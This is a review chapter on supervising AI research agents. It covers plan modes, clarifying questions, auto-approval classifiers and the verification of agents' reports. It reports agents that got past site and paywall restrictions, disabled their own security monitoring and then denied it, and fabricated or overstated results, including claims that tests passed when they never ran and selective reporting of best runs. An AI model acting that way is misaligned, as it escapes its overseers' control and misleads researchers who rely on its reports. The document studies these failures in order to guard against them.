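In a lab study in late 2024, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same model, GPT-4o. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat), but their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Most gave every step to the agent, partly from curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and stating what was new about the project. Short lab sessions may therefore exaggerate how much researchers want to delegate.

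The model is now old, but joint planning has since become a standard feature of coding agents, usually called "plan mode". *Magentic-UI* (2025) argues that effort at the start saves effort later. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this at Microsoft with 24 people who used a spreadsheet agent with and without a plan mode. With plan mode, participants stated 14% of their requirements after the agent had started editing, compared with 41% without it. They needed fewer rounds of refinement (1.4 instead of 2.2) but slightly more time overall (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8), and the finished spreadsheets were similar. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the agent's questions, since participants answered 88 of 99, while only two people edited the plan directly.

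A plan helps only if somebody reads it. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One plan looked sound but could not work because it missed a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Participants also warned that an agent may depart from an agreed plan. *Waypoint* cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which this happened frequently and a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

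Their own system, Waypoint, marks each assumption in a plan as supported by the code, attributed to an outside source, awaiting a test or merely asserted. It also shows the alternatives the agent rejected. Sixteen developers compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, they reported more control and directed more of their corrections at what the software should do and how to verify it. They also took longer to review and revise the plan. Their reported sense of control is weak evidence of better software, because they gave their ratings without seeing what the agents built from their plans.

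### When the agent should ask

However careful the plan, the agent will still come across gaps, and each time it has to ask or guess. *LHAW* (2026) lists three costs of asking: the interruption, the delay while work waits for an answer, and the trust that too many questions use up. An ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer exceeds these costs. In a simple version, if $q$ is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong guess and $C$ the total cost of asking, it should ask when

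$$qL > C.$$

Suppose an agent is about to start an eight-hour run and there is a one in ten chance that it has the wrong dataset. The expected loss from starting without asking is 48 minutes, so a question that takes the researcher two minutes to answer is worth asking. If the researcher has gone home and asking would delay the run until morning, the agent should probably state its assumption and start. This calculation assumes that the researcher would notice the wrong dataset the next day. If nobody would notice, the loss $L$ also includes a false result, and waiting may be the better choice.

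When an agent receives missing information also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 task variants and supplied it at fixed points during the run. The table gives results from two of their three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks with many tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair). The score is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

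| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constraints, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

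Clarifying the goal can still help after 10% of the run, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it loses nearly all its value by then is too strong. Even on MCP-Atlas, an answer at 30% still brought a quarter of the full gain, and in code repair late answers helped a good deal. Each row of injection results rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The safest conclusion is that early answers are usually better, and that how much value a late answer loses depends on how much work the agent has to undo.

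Agents often don't ask clarifying questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models don't ask by default and, even when encouraged to, have trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. Gulati and colleagues gave three models 100 sessions each on incomplete office tasks, with a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude 50%. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in fewer sessions, 3% compared with 11%, though the models differ in other ways as well. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

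The newer models in AM-Bench still rarely asked questions. On incomplete tasks, agents asked questions in 8.5–10.7% of runs with three of the four harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

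Zimmer and colleagues handle the trade-off by having the agent ask its questions before the run starts, while the researcher is still there to answer. After that, the agent follows a standing rule to finish everything that needs no input before it reports back. This keeps interruptions down, but the researcher still has to state any constraints the agent doesn't ask about.

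## Execute: what the agent does between check-ins

Once the researcher has answered the agent's questions and approved a plan, the agent works through its loop alone. In the fine-tuning project, one pass might go like this:

1. Read the context. The harness sends the model the instruction, the standing instructions and the record of the work so far.
2. Plan. The model picks a next step, such as a trial run of LoRA on 500 training examples.
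3. Call a tool. The model writes a command that starts the training script, and the harness runs it.
4. Read the result. The harness adds the output to the context. This time it is an error message, because the graphics processor has run out of memory.
5. Revise. The model edits the script so that it processes fewer examples at once.
6. Check. The model runs the script again and confirms that it finishes.
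7. Continue or stop. The agent begins another pass unless the goal looks met, the budget has run out or it needs an answer from the researcher.

Actual runs are less orderly, and an agent may make several tool calls before it revises or checks anything.

Zimmer and colleagues place this loop inside a slower one. The agent formalises an idea, implements it, evaluates it, analyses the outcome and updates its report, then starts the next experiment without waiting for anyone. A screenshot taken more than eight and a half hours into one of their sessions shows the agent managing six training runs in parallel, with three scheduled status checks. The token counter showed only about 39,000, because the agent uses no tokens while it waits for a run to finish.

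### Decisions that the instruction doesn't mention

The memory fix in step 5 looks harmless. But the number of examples processed at once affects which learning rate works best, so if the agent changes it for only one of the three methods, the comparison is no longer fair. The instruction says nothing about this, and Anthropic's finding that users make only about 20% of execution decisions suggests that such choices usually fall to the agent. Here are some others that can shape a result:

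| Situation during the run | What the agent might do | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Some records have missing values | Drop those rows | It describes only the complete records |
| Nobody specified a learning rate | Keep the library's default | A method that needs a different rate looks weak |
| The baseline's code won't run | Substitute another implementation | The new method competes with a different baseline |
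| One method runs out of memory | Shorten its inputs | The methods no longer see the same data |
| One of five repeated runs fails | Average the other four | An unstable method looks stable |

Any of these can be a reasonable choice, and a human assistant might make it too. The trouble comes when nobody mentions it.

Dropped rows can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the lab's benchmark has 1,000 questions and method A crashes on the 100 longest. The agent scores A on the other 900, of which A gets 720 right, and scores B on all 1,000, of which B gets 780 right. The results table shows A at 80% and B at 78%. But B leads if both are scored on the 900 questions A finished, where B got 750 right (83.3%), and also if A's crashes count as wrong answers, which lowers A's score to 72%.

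The agent's own check in step 6 can easily miss this, because the script finished and printed a score. Some safeguards depend less on the agent's judgement. In the framework of Zimmer and colleagues, an edit or an experiment run can trigger automatic checks. A check that required 1,000 scored questions per method would have caught the problem. The researcher can also supply fixed code for a step, such as the lab's own scoring script. Both safeguards only work for problems the researcher anticipated.

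### Notes and project files

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the harness sends it. Feng and Liu note that some models can take in up to a million tokens at a time, but a months-long project can exceed that. Models can also lose track of instructions well before their context window is full. OpenAI reports, in a post on the safety of long-running models, that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs and that training them on this helped. A constraint the researcher gave at the start may therefore have the least effect when the agent has worked the longest without a check-in.

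Feng and Liu point to three earlier systems as models for longer-term memory. MemGPT moves information between the model's limited context and a larger store, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. Generative Agents condenses observations into more general reflections and retrieves them when relevant. Voyager keeps a library of procedures that have worked so the agent can reuse them.

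Plain files can serve the same purpose, such as the standing instructions, to-do list and running report that Zimmer and colleagues use. The report also lets the researcher supervise the agent while it works, by reading the report from time to time and changing the priorities.

Notes also preserve bad decisions. Suppose the lab's LoRA code crashed in the first week, and the agent used another implementation with its default learning rate. If the agent records only "LoRA baseline: 71.3", it will treat that number as settled in later sessions and compare every new method against a weak baseline. A better entry would add that the score comes from an untuned substitute and that the lab's code still needs repair. Then the agent or the researcher can later see that the baseline is provisional.

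### Approving each action or watching the run

A researcher can supervise a run through permission prompts, where the agent waits for approval before each action, or through monitoring, where the agent acts freely and the researcher watches and interrupts when something looks wrong. Permission prompts can stop a mistake before it happens, but they show the work one command at a time. Monitoring makes it easier to see where the work is heading, but some mistakes will already have happened by the time the researcher steps in.

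In Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026, the median Claude Code turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

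These long turns matter because small mistakes accumulate. If each action had an independent 1% chance of including a bad decision, a turn of ten actions, about the average, would contain at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%,$$

and a turn of 100 actions with probability 63%. The 1% is only an illustration, and agents do repair some of their own mistakes.

As people gained experience, they moved from approving each action towards monitoring the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping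 in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they supply context or correct the agent in the middle of only about 3% of turns.

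Claude also stops on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before an action. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent may also not ask before dropping rows with missing values, because it finds that step easy.

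The study also covers Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People may be less involved in complex tasks because step-by-step approval gets impractical as the number of steps grows.

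Almost all the Claude Code evidence is about software, which is easy to test and compare before release. Anthropic expects the move to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the output takes the same expertise as producing it. Much research is like that, and a researcher who starts a run in the evening and reads the results in the morning isn't monitoring it, whatever the settings.

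### Automatic approval as the default

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions would run without routine permission prompts from 14 August 2026. Customers on its Enterprise plan could choose this setting, but it was not yet their default. In late October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. A beginner who keeps the default settings now meets Feng and Liu's condition that the agent work autonomously between checkpoints.

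In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The main argument for the change was that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which suggested to Anthropic that many were clicking without reading. The number by itself doesn't establish that. Let $d$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $h$ the share of dangerous ones that users reject, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that they reject anyway. The approval rate is then

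$$A = (1-d)(1-f) + d(1-h).$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and users reject 3% of the harmless ones. They approve 96.9% of all prompts if they catch every dangerous command and 97.0% if they catch none. When dangerous commands are rare, careful and careless users have nearly the same approval rate, so the only way to learn $h$ is to plant dangerous commands and see whether users reject them.

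In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| Who caught the dangerous command | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
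| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers had no files of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a researcher with a year of data on the same disk, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its classifier blocked harmless ones in the study. It evidently doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a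 company that uses it, included a block. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that the classifier probably beats habitual clicking, but the size of its advantage in a real lab is unknown.

A second comparison, from real use in May and June 2026, provides weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it is if the systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily.

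Many users had already turned off some or all of the older default's permission checks. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A classifier is safer than that, but it still missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks built to defeat it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

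In research, the classifier mainly protects files, data and shared machines. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Zimmer and colleagues get some of the same protection from a sandbox, a closed container that keeps an unattended agent away from the rest of the computer.

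Neither measure would catch the 100 missing benchmark questions, because leaving them out doesn't destroy anything. A permission prompt probably wouldn't have caught them either, because the researcher would have been asked whether to run the evaluation script and would have needed to open it to find the filter. So the new default removes little scientific oversight.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of these rejections may be ordinary requests for changes, and the practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* admitted to approving plans they had only skimmed. Still, people seem to engage more when asked about the approach than about a single command. A researcher who gives up permission prompts would do well to keep plan approval and add checkpoints where a local decision could change the finding.

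### What developers ask of the agent

With fewer prompts, more depends on whether the agent stays within its task. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions as appropriate, control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that an agent with an underspecified instruction should fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

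Anthropic similarly trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and auto mode adds an outside check on irreversible steps. Stopping to ask before those steps needn't take much time, because by the autonomy study's estimate, only 0.8% of agents' actions on the developer interface appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These rules are better at preventing side effects outside the task than at protecting the research finding. An agent that drops 100 questions or keeps a default learning rate has filled in a detail without side effects, which is roughly what the Model Spec asks for. The researcher has to specify separately which details are scientific decisions.

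### The October 2026 incidents

Agents don't always follow these rules. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier in the year. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

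The restricted-data case is the closest to ordinary research. An agent told to assemble a dataset might get past a paywall and leave the researcher with a complete, well-organised file that the lab has no right to use.

Later that month, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One had been told not to send messages while searching Slack, the workplace chat service. During a later repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed the monitoring while moving a program to a new system, in order to match a reference version. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence,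 but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

The reports show that an agent can apply an instruction well beyond what its author meant. The Slack instruction was reasonable, and the person who gave it had no reason to add that it did not apply to security alerts. The reports can't show how often this happens, because companies choose which cases to publish and don't say how many runs went well.

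Incidents on long runs have also led OpenAI to change how it supervises its own agents. It paused internal use of one new model and rebuilt its safety system to monitor whole runs, because a series of actions can add up to something that no single action reveals. A researcher who relies on the agent's own account has less protection. ABC News reports that the agent that removed the monitoring told its user it had not. The user could have discovered the removal only by looking at the code.

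## Present: what the agent reports back and what it leaves out

The user in that last case had only the agent's word that the monitoring was still in place. Researchers are often in a similar position when a run ends, because they judge the agent's report rather than the work itself. The agent chooses what to include in the report, which limits what the researcher can notice. The table that put method A ahead of method B looked complete, but it didn't show that the agent had scored A on fewer questions.

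An agent can present its work in four layers. Each records what happened more directly than the one before, and most also take longer to read.

| Layer | In the fine-tuning project | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A paragraph that names the winner | Almost every step and decision |
| Artefacts | Code, score files, the results table, figures | Runs the agent deleted, versions it overwrote |
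| Checks | Test results, a count of scored questions, a rerun | Anything the checks didn't cover |
| Full trace | Every command, output and edit in order | Little, but the line that matters may be one in thousands |

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much access to code and logs helps in detecting flaws in automated research. They had a language model look for four methodological flaws, such as training on test data, in projects from two automated research systems. For each flaw they used 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and logs. The model is now old, and the researchers planted some of the flaws themselves, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them.

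### How much a summary omits

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of real programming sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 out of 1 at reconstructing the types of action the agent had taken.

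A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so leaving things out isn't a fault in itself. But the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. For example, an agent that planned to tune each method separately but used one learning rate for all of them to save time might still report separate tuning. The measure of resemblance is coarse because it uses so few claims per report.

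In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports sampled from the same collection. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 100 of those contained more than one. In a separate set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took a mean of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.7 minutes of agent time (median 5.6). These times exclude the minutes people spent reading and thinking. The effects of errors that went unnoticed are unknown.

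### Missing runs and missing data

An agent may leave out a run because it failed, or report a run that never took place. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers in directions proposed by scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, compared each paper with its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check, and 68 of those claimed work the agent had not done.

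In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent built its completion check from the same script, so the check showed "41/41" runs finished even though four planned runs had never started.

The total of 114 makes the papers look worse than they were, because one failed item was enough to fail a paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the verdicts and found that the papers failed 469 of 2,376 integrity items, about 20%. Some failures were small, such as a paper that claimed ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

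Results also varied widely by agent. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, while six of the nine agents had no papers that passed. Astra's result calls for caution because it was judging its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, it ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed 12 papers, compared with Astra's six, so the ranking seems more reliable than the pass rate.

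An agent's report can also leave out changes to the data. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2, a successor to the system described in the first section, test data in which they had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so a method that learned the true rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. In five of 20 runs the system used only part of the data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the change. It was detectable here because the scores were impossibly high for the data provided, but an ordinary benchmark has no such limit on accuracy.

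### The best of many attempts

Repeated runs of the same method give slightly different scores, so the best of many will usually beat the average. If the scores vary normally around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ runs is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is about 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of 20 runs will look about 1.1 points better than the method really is. That is roughly two thirds of the lead over LoRA that the one successful variant had in the first section. An agent that reports only this run has told the truth about the run and misled the reader about the method.

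Luo and colleagues tested whether two systems choose results by their test scores, which researchers are supposed to consult only once, at the end. Each system had to pick one of five candidate projects, ranked by their results on training and validation data. In the original set, the test scores followed the same ranking. In the altered set, Luo and colleagues reversed the order of the test scores, so the lowest-ranked candidate had the best one. Each percentage comes from 200 trials.

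| System | Picked the top-ranked candidate: original | Altered | Picked the bottom-ranked candidate: original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were clearly influenced by the test scores, and a researcher who saw only the winning project couldn't have known.

More recent agents have done something similar. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that went beyond the task. It is unclear how common this is. In *Into the Unknown*, the papers failed only 5% of the items on selective reporting, but that kind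 of omission may be harder for a judge to find.

### Claims stronger than the evidence

Most false claims in coding reports exaggerate real work. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted or corrected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The work was real, but the agent had uploaded it to the wrong repository, so the user's request was unfinished.

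Another 7% of the claims presented an unproven cause as established. One agent told a user that an audio component produced silence, though its tests had not isolated that component from the others. An agent in the fine-tuning project would make the same error if it reported that variant B wins because of its new scaling rule, when the experiment had also changed the learning rate. Checking the score would not reveal the error.

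### Invented sources and misplaced numbers

An invented reference is comparatively easy to catch. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) counts a citation as invented if its identifier appears in the final report but in none of the agent's search results. This test needs only a text search, if someone kept the search log. *ScientistOne* (2026) also checks each reference against the published record, because an agent can attach a false description to a real paper.

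Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to trace 211 reported results from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers back to the agent's files. They traced 158 to the right place. Another 47 existed in the files but belonged to a different run, metric or dataset, and only six had no source there. After weighting the sample to represent all the results, they found that misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. The six without a source weren't necessarily invented, since an agent might calculate a value without saving it.

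One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time, in seconds, that a step had taken. Another paper credited the proposed method with the baseline's score. A researcher who searches the files for such a number will find it and may feel reassured. In the study, this simple search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

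### Checks that never ran

In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files and had not run them. They checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36, though they did not choose the sample to represent reports in general. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a more extreme case in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks but had verified none. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the agent's developers built the checks into the system.

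Agents can also test one version and deliver another. In *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build other agents, six reports on newly created agents contained unsupported claims. In four of these, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program worked on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

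Other tests found much better behaviour. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small repositories with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Agents seem more reliable on short tasks with an obvious test than on open-ended research, although these studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

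### When the report is 249 files long

An agent that reports everything can give the researcher a lot to review. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) studied 58,746 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. A human investigator set the questions and priorities, and an LLM agent wrote and ran the analysis code. The agent's seven scripts produced 249 files, 167 of them figures. The investigator reviewed the output in rounds and changed the rules, particularly for projects in the ambiguous category "Other", and the agent then reran the analyses.

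Checking each figure for one minute would take two hours and 47 minutes per round. Much of that time would be wasted if many figures depended on the same faulty rule, because they would all repeat the mistake and seem to confirm one another. It makes more sense to read the seven scripts first, then the few figures that support the main conclusions. This would still miss errors made before the scripts ran. A language model had already labelled 9,363 of the projects as AI research, and a figure can't show which labels are wrong, so the researcher also needs to see a sample of the original abstracts beside their labels.

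### A log that connects claims to runs

A provenance log lets the researcher trace a result back to what produced it. Feng and Liu propose a minimal set of fields to record for every turn. The questions in the table apply these fields to the fine-tuning project.

| Field | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Did the agent change the scoring rule after it had seen the scores? |
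| Exact model identifier and version | Could a model update explain why a second attempt went differently? |
| System prompt and user prompt | Had the researcher asked for separate tuning? |
| Tool calls with their arguments | Which learning rates did the agent try for each method? |
| Tool outputs, or hashes of bulky ones | Did a run crash, and how many questions did the script score? |
| Final response | What did the agent tell the researcher? |
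| References to files written or changed | Which version of the code produced the table? |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It shows whether the file has changed but can't restore it, so the lab still has to store the file. Feng and Liu think none of this is technically difficult. They say the obstacles are a lack of discipline and the fact that existing tools rarely record tool outputs, model versions and file hashes together.

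Reading the log is harder, because it is organised by turn and the researcher wants to check a claim. Even a complete log can contain a misplaced number. Some systems therefore add a record for each claim. *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes a log that links claims to their evidence and lists the reviewer's comments, the manuscript owner's decision and any open risks. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent marks whether each claim is exploratory, and one command regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without using AI. The records are append-only, so the agent may add entries but not rewrite old ones. Setting this up takes time, and regenerating a number shows only that the code produces it.

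Software can do some of the checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that matches each number to a result file and checks whether the surrounding words describe the same quantity. Of the 85 numbers it certified in their labelled samples, 78 were traceable. But it certifies only about 23% of all results, and most of those it leaves out are traceable, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of an error. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report, the log and guidance based on their categories of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to look for them.

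### Structured artefacts in place of chat history

*QUIT* addresses the more basic problem that many research decisions are hard to find in long chats. The platform divides a project into four stages: Query, Understand, Implement and Tell. Each stage records its decisions and outputs in structured artefacts, and the next stage works from these instead of the whole conversation. A researcher can inspect the artefacts to find which stage went wrong and repair it. This also avoids the expense of repeatedly sending the model a long history.

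However, somebody has to decide in advance what the artefacts will contain, and a fixed form can leave out decisions that nobody anticipated, as the prepared list did in the experiment with AI analysts. Agents may also fail to fill in the form. *Into the Unknown* required records such as a plan written before the evaluation, a log for each run and a list of attempted work, yet 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records.

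### Uncertainty and discarded paths

An easier remedy is to tell the agent to report what failed, what it abandoned and what it doubts. Such admissions seem trustworthy. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, while all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. A researcher with little time should therefore check claims of success first.

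However, an agent can admit a flaw without fixing it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* warns that agents frequently identify the central defect in their own work and then deliver the finding unchanged. In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues inspected, the agent recognised an unmet requirement but only documented it or settled for a weaker solution. Each caveat also makes the report longer, and a page of routine warnings can make the important one easy to miss. It helps to ask the agent for the doubts that could change the conclusion, along with a check that would settle each one.

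### One experiment, two reports

The following reports are an illustration, and the experiment is invented. The agent planned five runs each of LoRA and a variant called B. This is a poor report:

> Variant B outperforms LoRA by 1.3 points on the lab's benchmark (81.9% vs 80.6%). All checks pass. The results folder contains the table and 24 figures.

And this is a useful one:

> B may be slightly better than LoRA, but there is not enough evidence from these runs to tell. LoRA averaged 80.6% over five runs. B averaged 81.0% over four, and its fifth run has no score because training broke down. The difference is 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.4. I tried three learning rates for LoRA and seven for B, and chose between them using validation data. LoRA did best at the highest rate I tried, so it may need a higher one. I scored every finished run on all 1,000 questions, but I have not checked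 whether any of those questions also appear in the training data. I dropped a larger version of B after two runs (79.8% and 80.1%). The file runs.csv links each score to its log. Should I try higher learning rates for LoRA and investigate B's failed run? This would take about six hours.

The poor report compares B's best run with LoRA's average. Both numbers are in the files, so looking them up would not reveal the problem. The useful report takes perhaps a minute longer to read, but it gives the researcher a reason to withhold judgement and something specific to do next. Any line could still be wrong, so the researcher should open runs.csv and check a few scores against their logs, starting with the run that failed.

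## Evaluate: what checking the work costs and what it catches

A researcher can compare a few scores in runs.csv with their logs in perhaps ten minutes. Deciding whether the comparison between LoRA and variant B is fair takes much longer, because the researcher has to know which settings could affect the ranking, find out how the agent handled each one, and judge whether any difference explains the result. If this check takes longer than running the experiment themselves, delegating it has saved the researcher no time.

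### Why review can cost as much as the work

Feng and Liu argue that review often comes close to that limit. To judge a 200-line script that someone else wrote, a reader must first reconstruct the author's logic, and Feng and Liu think this takes more focused effort than writing the script. Writing is slower, but the writer comes to understand the logic in the process.

Once there is a plan, the effort of generating an output grows roughly with its length. To check the output, a reviewer has to work out the intended computation, trace the output against it, and decide whether each departure is a harmless variation or an error. The effort of checking also grows with length, but it depends as well on how many inferences rest on earlier ones, because a reviewer who skips a level can miss a mistake that later steps build on. Checking takes the same expertise as doing the work, since a person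 who couldn't have chosen the right statistical test is unlikely to notice that the agent chose the wrong one.

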